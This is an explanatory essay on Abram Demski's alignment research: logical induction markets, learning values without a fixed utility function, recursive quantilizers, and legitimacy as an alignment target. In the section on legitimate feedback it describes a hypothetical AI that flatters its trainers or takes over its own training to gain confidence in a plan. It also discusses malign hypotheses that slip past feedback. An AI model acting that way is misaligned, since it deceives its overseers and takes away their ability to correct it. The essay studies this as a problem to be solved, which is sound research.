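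Prices can also rise before proofs appear. If a program can efficiently list a series of theorems, a logical inductor eventually gives the nth theorem a high probability by day n, even if its proof takes much longer to appear. "Logical Induction" compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

A logical inductor also obeys the rule that today's belief should equal the expected value of a later belief, with an error that shrinks to zero. Section 4.12 of the paper proves a stronger result, which is roughly:

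P<sub>now</sub>(A | P<sub>later</sub>(A) > p) ≥ p

Suppose a logical inductor thinks A is unlikely. Its probability for A, given that it will later be more than 95% sure of A, should still be at least 95%. This would be wrong for a sentence like "my later price for this sentence will be below 50 cents", which is false if the later price is 50 cents or more. The exact theorem avoids the problem by using a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one. Demski thinks Skyrms's condition of trust in one's own future beliefs is a little too strong for this reason.

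### What Demski sees in it for learning values

In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski compares logical induction with Solomonoff induction, an older ideal of learning. Solomonoff induction considers every computer program that might be producing its observations, gives simpler programs a higher prior probability, and updates by Bayes' rule on each new observation. Demski says Solomonoff induction deals only with cases where the truth is among its hypotheses. Logical induction doesn't need to assume this.

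This is attractive for learning values. In the marking example, the Bayesian system's prior had to allow for hunger affecting teachers' corrections. In a market, a trader with no theory of grammar could bet against corrections made before lunch, and it would gain influence if it won its bets.

Solomonoff induction also handles process-level feedback badly. As in the earlier example with three hypotheses, deleting a malign program makes its near-copies more probable. A person could never finish deleting these copies, because adding a line that does nothing makes a new program, so there are infinitely many. According to Demski, the problem arises because Solomonoff induction has good guarantees for predicting observations but none for updates about the hypotheses themselves.

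Demski considered adding second-level hypotheses that predict which first-level ones are malign. These could generalise from a person's judgements, but they are as likely to be malign themselves, and nobody could give feedback on them. A commenter suggested a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts and modifies the system, including itself. Demski agreed that the difficulty might not take years to overcome, but he thought it was real. How far the system endorses a hypothesis could depend on how far it endorses that same hypothesis. New evidence would change the standing of some hypotheses, and then of others that they count for or against, which seems to violate Bayes' rule.

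Logical induction in its current form does not solve this problem. Its traders profit from errors in the prices, but the deductive process gives feedback only on sentences, not on the traders.

### The judge that is never wrong

The comparison with human feedback fails at the deductive process, because its outputs are final. When it outputs a sentence, the price goes to $1, and traders who bet against the sentence can't win their money back. This makes sense for proofs, but if people's labels replaced proofs, every label would be treated as certain, which Demski wants to avoid.

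The deductive process could instead announce only that a person gave a certain label. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their framework could also handle non-mathematical data, such as the pixels of a webcam image, so it could handle labels too. But then no announcement would settle whether the labelled answer was actually good. Traders could make money by predicting labels, while the trader that bet against corrections made before lunch might never get paid. The theorems guarantee that the price of "this answer is good" would converge, and that it would stay strictly between $0 and $1 if the announcements left the question open, but they do not guarantee that it would converge to a sensible value.

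Logical induction also assumes classical logic. Demski points out in *Market Logic I* (2025) that the paper's market builds it in by allowing bets on every combination of sentences using "and", "or" and "not". He reports that Sam Eisenstat has privately worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, in which the prices of a sentence and its negation need not add up to $1. The choice of logic matters because Demski wants to keep every rule of reasoning open to correction.

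### Replacing the judge with traders

In his February 2025 post *Judgements*, Demski responds by treating the judge as another trader. Settling a bet has the same effect as offering to buy every winning share for $1. So the deductive process can be seen as a trader that has unlimited money and that people outside the system happen to trust completely.

Other traders could then give weaker evidence, either by pushing a price only part of the way to $0 or $1 or by having only a limited amount to spend. This resembles virtual evidence. Demski's example is an "Occam trader", which buys sentences in proportion to their simplicity. Some of these sentences will later be proved and earn it money. Others will never be settled, but its purchases still affect their prices. Demski uses "judgement" for anything that can serve as both a prediction and evidence. A philosophical intuition, for instance,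 can count against a theory, but people may also give it up when it conflicts with stronger judgements.

The theorems of 2016 do not cover this kind of market. Demski argues that giving the deductive process unlimited money does no harm, because it never reverses a judgment and so only moves money from the traders who bet against it to those who bet with it. But if a trader with unlimited money alternated weekly between holding a price at 39 cents and at 61 cents, the trader that buys below 40 and sells above 60 could take money from it forever. This case is important for learning norms because people do change their minds about their feedback. Demski suggests that some other traders could safely have unlimited money, such as one that keeps a sentence's price from falling below 5 cents, as long as a deductive process with unlimited money does not refute the same sentence. He has no general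 definition of which traders are safe. *Market Logic I*, from November 2025, develops the idea that a rich enough trader can do the judge's job from inside the market, but it is explicitly an incomplete sketch.

In *Judgements*, Demski also wrote that reinforcement learning works for language models on tasks with good feedback, such as mathematics and, to a lesser extent, programming. He thought it worked less well when feedback on the final answer is about as fallible as the reasoning that led to it. The legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) is consistent with this view, but it was one model with one proxy, and a better reward might have worked.

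### Letting the trainer add traders

In *Complete Feedback*, a post from November 2024, Demski proposes that the person training the system should be able to insert any trader into the market. In reinforcement learning, the trainer can only give rewards, so she cannot rule out the hypothesis that whatever gets rewarded is good. In the market, she could insert a trader that bets against this hypothesis.

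She could also give feedback on a way of thinking by inserting a trader that calculates what another trader is about to do and places the opposite orders, which cancels the other's influence. This process-level feedback does not generalise automatically, because cancelling one trader leaves its near-copies in place, just as deleting one program does. The inserted trader would have to recognise the whole class of similar traders.

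Demski thinks complete feedback is in some sense necessary for safety, but not nearly sufficient. He expects that a modified logical induction criterion could guarantee good learning from every kind of feedback, but he lists this as an open question. When a reader asked for the mathematics, he agreed the idea needed a better write-up.

The original construction supports a small part of the proposal. Adding one trader with a limited budget would not break the criterion, because the other traders can win no more from it than its budget. But a trainer who keeps adding traders also keeps adding money, and the existing proof no longer applies unless the budgets shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite. A limited budget also lets the market overrule the trainer, because a trader that keeps losing its bets will run out of money. This is useful if the trainer was wrong, but it would also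 happen if she was right and the other feedback was wrong.

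## From beliefs to values: learning without a fixed foundation

Demski applies the same approach to values. If an agent can have reasonable beliefs without basing them on evidence it is certain of, perhaps it can also have reasonable preferences without a fixed utility function, which gives every possible world a number for how good it is.

### Preferences without a utility function

Before writing the agenda, Demski argued for this in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). He prefers a framework from Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns probabilities and expected utilities to events it can think about, and complete descriptions of the world need not exist. In the view he rejects, a utility function computes a number from a complete physical description of the universe, so if the agent cares about beauty, the function has to compute what is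 beautiful from the positions of particles.

The expected utilities do have to be consistent with each other. Suppose someone values a picnic at 8 if it stays dry and at 0 if it rains, and thinks rain is 25% likely. She must then value the picnic at 6, the probability-weighted average. If she later decides that a wet picnic would be worth 4, her value for the picnic rises to 7. She can make this revision without knowing how good every possible world is.

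Demski's main example is an agent that gains 10 units of utility if it ever presses a certain button and loses 10 if it never does. A program that reads the history of the world day by day can't compute this utility function, because if the agent never presses the button, the program will keep reading forever. But the agent can still estimate its utility. If it thinks it is 80% likely to press the button eventually, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6, and it can lower this figure as days go by without a press.

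A reviewer of the post replied that this works only when the probabilities are easy to compute. If the agent will press the button when a randomly chosen computer program finishes running, no algorithm can compute the probability that the agent will ever press it. The reviewer also pointed to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which agents can care about high-level things and still have utility functions. So Demski has not shown that we must abandon utility functions, and he later said he had set up a "false dichotomy" by combining three separate points. For learning values, he needs only the weaker claim that an agent can act on estimates of utility, and revise them, without a final formula.

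In a logical inductor, utility could be one more uncertain quantity for the market to estimate. Demski warns that if waiting has some benefit, such an agent might put off pressing a button forever, believing every day that it would press it later, because that belief might never be proven wrong. He considers this an alignment problem and asks how people could give a system feedback that prevents such mistakes.

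### What "should" depends on

The philosophical companion to *Learning Normativity* begins with the question of what someone should do. The answer depends on her goals and her beliefs, including her beliefs about her goals if she is unsure of them. She also needs a decision theory, a rule for turning goals and beliefs into choices, and she may be unsure which one is right. People can reasonably doubt how to use any list of inputs, however long, and whatever helps to answer that doubt is another input. Demski wants a system to learn all these levels. He guesses that human values consist of everything people would find if they kept unpacking "should" forever.

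Demski answers the possible objection that this explanation never ends by arguing that descriptions have to end somewhere, but norms do not. Descriptively, a person's values are in her brain, and the facts about them are facts about what she would do and which arguments she would accept. But if she asks what she ought to value, she can question any answer, including her way of questioning. Demski draws here on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who argues that people can use their full intelligence to examine an assumption even if their intelligence is founded on it.

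Demski worries that many approaches to value learning focus on descriptive facts. They settle for a proxy, such as what people say they value or what their choices reveal. More careful definitions also have flaws. For example, one could define a person's values as what she would conclude after thinking for a very long time, but she might go mad or her values might drift. Demski imagines that people could give a system this definition, explain what is wrong with it, and then give feedback on how the system reasons about the flaw.

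A commenter asked when people could stop giving feedback if there is always another level. Demski replied that they could stop once the system had learned enough general lessons to produce the feedback they would have given at higher levels. The system would still be uncertain about human values, but in roughly the same way people are.

### Rules of thumb in place of foundations

Demski sees the same pattern in theories of belief. A strict Bayesian might treat three things as fixed: the axioms of probability, Bayes' rule, and a prior that favours simple hypotheses. Demski thinks all three are more like rules of thumb. The axioms describe an ideal that nobody can compute, and they don't specify how to reason with limited time. Bayes' rule does not cover every reasonable change of belief. Simplicity matters a great deal, but a simple hypothesis can still be malign.

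Logical induction is a candidate for the right foundation because it makes progress on all three problems, but Demski asks whether we need to find a foundational level at all. If the old foundations turned out to be rules of thumb, logical induction might too. He wants a theory that people can use while they are unsure what the foundation is, and that would "get out of the way" if someone found one. He is not against looking for one.

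One objection is that a theory covering every level is just one more level on top. Demski answers with an analogy to two kinds of infinite number. Ordinal numbers describe positions in a sequence, and after the first infinite position, ω, comes another, ω + 1. Cardinal numbers describe how many things there are, and adding one thing to an infinite collection leaves its size the same. Demski wants a level that works like an infinite cardinal, overseeing itself so that adding another overseer would change nothing. He calls this "collapsing" the levels.

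The analogy explains the goal, but it doesn't show that such a system exists. Jérémy noted that it could exist only if all the levels together contain a finite amount of useful information. If each higher level gave more important feedback than the one below, no learner could absorb it all.

Another commenter preferred circular justification, in which people hold some beliefs and values fixed while revising others, like sailors repairing a ship at sea. Demski doesn't object to the circularity, but he complains that such theories usually rely on a fixed definition of coherence, which he thinks should also be open to revision.

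### Bunthut's objection

The commenter Bunthut saw a tension in the proposal. A formal theory needs assumptions, but a system built on them apparently can't revise them. If the system could revise anything, no principle of rationality would constrain it, and its only limits would be physical.

Demski compared his goal to a programmable computer, whose hardware is rigid but built with very few assumptions about which programs will run on it. Solomonoff induction has more assumptions built in. It can learn a wide variety of programs, but it can never learn that Bayes' rule is the wrong way to choose between them. Demski wants something between a programmable computer and Solomonoff induction, with a fixed learning system that can learn any way of selecting hypotheses.

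Bunthut said this was close to the point of the objection. A person's neurons keep learning in their own way, whether or not she thinks that way is valid. But Bunthut added that an AI may eventually have to consider running on different hardware, and that people don't fully trust their own hardware either.

Demski concedes in his reply that something stays fixed, which makes the proposal more plausible but also reveals a drawback. A computer can run almost any program because it guarantees almost nothing about what the program will do. Similarly, the fewer assumptions Demski builds into the learner, the more its good behaviour will depend on what people teach it and on its initial state.

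Bunthut also asked what confused beliefs would mean in such a system. For example, many children believe for a while that the words of their own language are the real words for things. Demski suggested that such a belief gets its meaning from the inferences people draw from it, such as that one can learn the real word by asking a parent. Bunthut answered that confused beliefs have no consistent use to describe, and that a full enough description would include how the believer comes to see the confusion and give it up. This is also a problem for learning values, because some of the ideas people use to describe what they want may be confused in the same way.

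### Recursive quantilizers

*Learning Normativity* ends with Demski's attempt to design a system that learns at every level. The design is based on quantilizers, which optimise only mildly because their value function may be wrong. A quantilizer takes a value function, a "safe" distribution of outputs that rarely includes catastrophes, and a percentage. It ranks the outputs by value and picks at random from that top percentage of the safe distribution.

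The earlier example with three possible answers shows why this helps. Always giving C, the answer with the highest reward, lowered average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.4. Suppose a quantilizer instead uses the model's ordinary answers as its safe distribution and picks from the top 50%. That half contains all the C answers, which are 2% of the total, and A answers, which are the other 48%. The quantilizer then gives C 4% of the time and A 96% of the time, and average acceptability rises to 0.88.

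In Demski's design, the system has to learn the value function, the safe distribution and the percentage, and it learns each by quantilizing. It works with packages that each contain all three, along with an output such as a plan or a text. One step goes as follows:

1. The system draws three packages at random.
2. It takes the value function from the first, the safe distribution from the second and the percentage from the third.
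3. It quantilizes with these and produces a new package.

The system repeats this until another round would leave the distribution of packages unchanged. Then it draws one package and gives the user its output. An extra level would make no difference, as in the analogy with cardinal numbers. People can give feedback on outputs, value functions, or how a package judges other packages, and the system turns all of it into evidence about which packages it should have started with.

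Demski thought this approach did well on learning at all levels and on doing without a perfect loss function. But he called the lack of reinterpretable feedback "a big failing". Someone has to decide how each piece of feedback translates into evidence about packages, and that translation is then fixed. Even if the system learns a better way to interpret feedback about values, it still applies the original translation to the feedback it receives.

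He also found that malign starting packages could select harmless-looking packages with subtle bugs, then disappear from later rounds. Feedback against malign packages in the final distribution would come too late, because they would no longer be there. People could remove particular malign packages from the starting distribution, but the system would not generalise from this. The only solution Demski could see was to restrict the starting distributions to those that further rounds leave unchanged, but he had no practical method for finding them.

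Jérémy found this part of the post too technical for a research agenda that had not yet defined "feedback", "process" or "learning". The design is still useful because it shows that a system with no top level in its mathematics can still have one in practice. In this design, the starting distribution and the rule for translating feedback are both top levels in practice.

A commenter proposed a different way to make feedback reinterpretable, in which the system assumes that a person is trying to tell it something and infers why she chose that message. In the word game Codenames, for example, a player who hears the clue "blue" may guess "sky" and "sapphire", because her partner would probably have said "weather" for "sky" and "water". Demski agreed that a system must model feedback as communication, which his own design did not do. But he thought that starting from one model of communication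 would build that model in permanently, and the commenter largely accepted this.

### Which changes of mind to trust

A system with no final beliefs needs some way to tell learning from corruption. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1% chance that she can fly, and she is about to take a pill that will make her 99% sure of it. She would be foolish to start believing that she can fly, even though the rule that today's belief should equal the expected value of tomorrow's requires her to be 99% sure already. If she breaks the rule, a bookie could take her money.

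In his post on radical probabilism, Demski says that a radical probabilist has an idea of what good reasoning is, and trusts her later beliefs only if they come from it. When a reader asked how this followed from the axioms, Demski admitted that it didn't. He called it the sensible interpretation of the axioms and said the idea needed more development.

A logical inductor comes to trust its own later prices, meaning the prices that its mathematical definition implies. It has no such reason to trust whatever its computer outputs tomorrow, since a cosmic ray might have corrupted the calculation. But outside influences can also be good, since both people and logical inductors learn from outside sources. Demski left open what distinguishes a good influence from a corrupting one.

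### Legitimate feedback

Demski took up this question in *Legitimate Deliberation*, a November 2025 post about what could justify trusting an AI's conclusions without checking them. He presents legitimacy as a better target for alignment than learning values directly.

He starts with endorsement. Roughly, Alice endorses Bob's opinion about X if:

P<sub>Alice</sub>(X | P<sub>Bob</sub>(X) is between a and b) is between a and b

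For instance, if she supposes that Bob's probability for rain is between 70% and 80%, her own probability on that supposition is in the same range. The same definition works for expected utilities, so Alice can defer to Bob about what is good as well as what is true. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should always endorse its own future opinions. Demski thinks this is unrealistic for people, who forget what they had for lunch and are sometimes drunk or exhausted.

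He then imagines an AI that does endorse all its future opinions, including those it will have after people retrain it. Suppose it predicts on Tuesday that people will train it on Wednesday to believe it should have shut down on Tuesday. It then believes this already and shuts down. If it predicts that they will tell it on Wednesday to shut down at once, it spends Tuesday preparing. In effect, people can send corrections back in time. Such an AI seems very corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it and shut it down.

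But this AI also trusts opinions that it gets by cheating. Suppose it thinks a plan is 30% likely to be good, and knows that if it flatters its trainers for a week, they will train it to be 95% sure. Since it trusts its future opinion, it now thinks the plan would be 95% likely to be good if it flattered them first. It could similarly take over its training process and teach itself that doing so was right. Demski concludes that "in a practical sense, it is not corrigible at all".

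Demski's remedy is for the AI to trust its future beliefs only as far as it expects to reach them legitimately. It should treat the 95% the way the woman in the earlier example should treat her belief after the pill, and keep its estimate at 30%. It would then gain nothing, in its own judgment, from manipulating people, but would still accept honest corrections. The trainers have obligations too, because the AI would be wrong to trust them as much as Demski wants if they deliberately taught it false things.

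This depends on the AI knowing what counts as manipulation. Demski doesn't expect a simple definition. He lists dozens of features that can make reasoning more trustworthy, among them valid logic, few assumptions, a fair trial, and a chance for people to object. He also doesn't recommend that an AI search for whatever conclusion people would endorse most, because it would probably find one that exploits a flaw in their judgement. People and AIs would have to improve their understanding of legitimacy together.

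For this to be safe, an AI with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy must tend to correct its errors over time rather than add to them. Demski hopes for a mathematical guarantee that the AI would be cautious when different readings of its training disagree. However, he says an AI that had learned to avoid all but a few forms of manipulation could still be catastrophic. His argument therefore needs a measure of how close to correct the AI's idea of legitimacy must be, and he does not provide one. Without it, legitimacy may be as risky a target as human values.

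### Conflicting standards and starting intuitions

A commenter on *Legitimate Deliberation* raised the further problem that people's ideas of legitimacy conflict. Two slightly different versions of what people accept as good reasoning could each correct themselves over time and end up in different places. The commenter suggested making choices that seem legitimate at each step, without demanding guarantees for every principle.

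Demski's list supports this objection. It includes both democratic decisions and a strong consensus among experts, and these can conflict, for example over whether to build a nuclear power station. Demski says he means a standard that is more global than any one person's, but this does not settle which feature should take priority. The objection weakens his case against manipulation less, since people with very different views of expertise can agree that nobody should drug the voters or the experts.

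The other objection is to logical induction as a model for philosophy. In mathematics, proofs eventually settle many bets. A commenter on Demski's February 2025 post about judgements pointed out that philosophy has nothing similar, so people's conclusions seem to be supported only by the intuitions they start with. People with different intuitions would then reach different answers, even to questions that seem to have objective ones.

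Demski had made a related point in 2020 about how far one logical inductor should trust another. He said, relying on an unpublished theorem, that they eventually have reason to trust each other on matters where they get enough feedback. He saw no reason for one to trust the other on sentences that no proof can settle, even if the other had thought for much longer. Many questions about values may be of this kind, and for those, how much money each trader starts with could permanently affect the answer.
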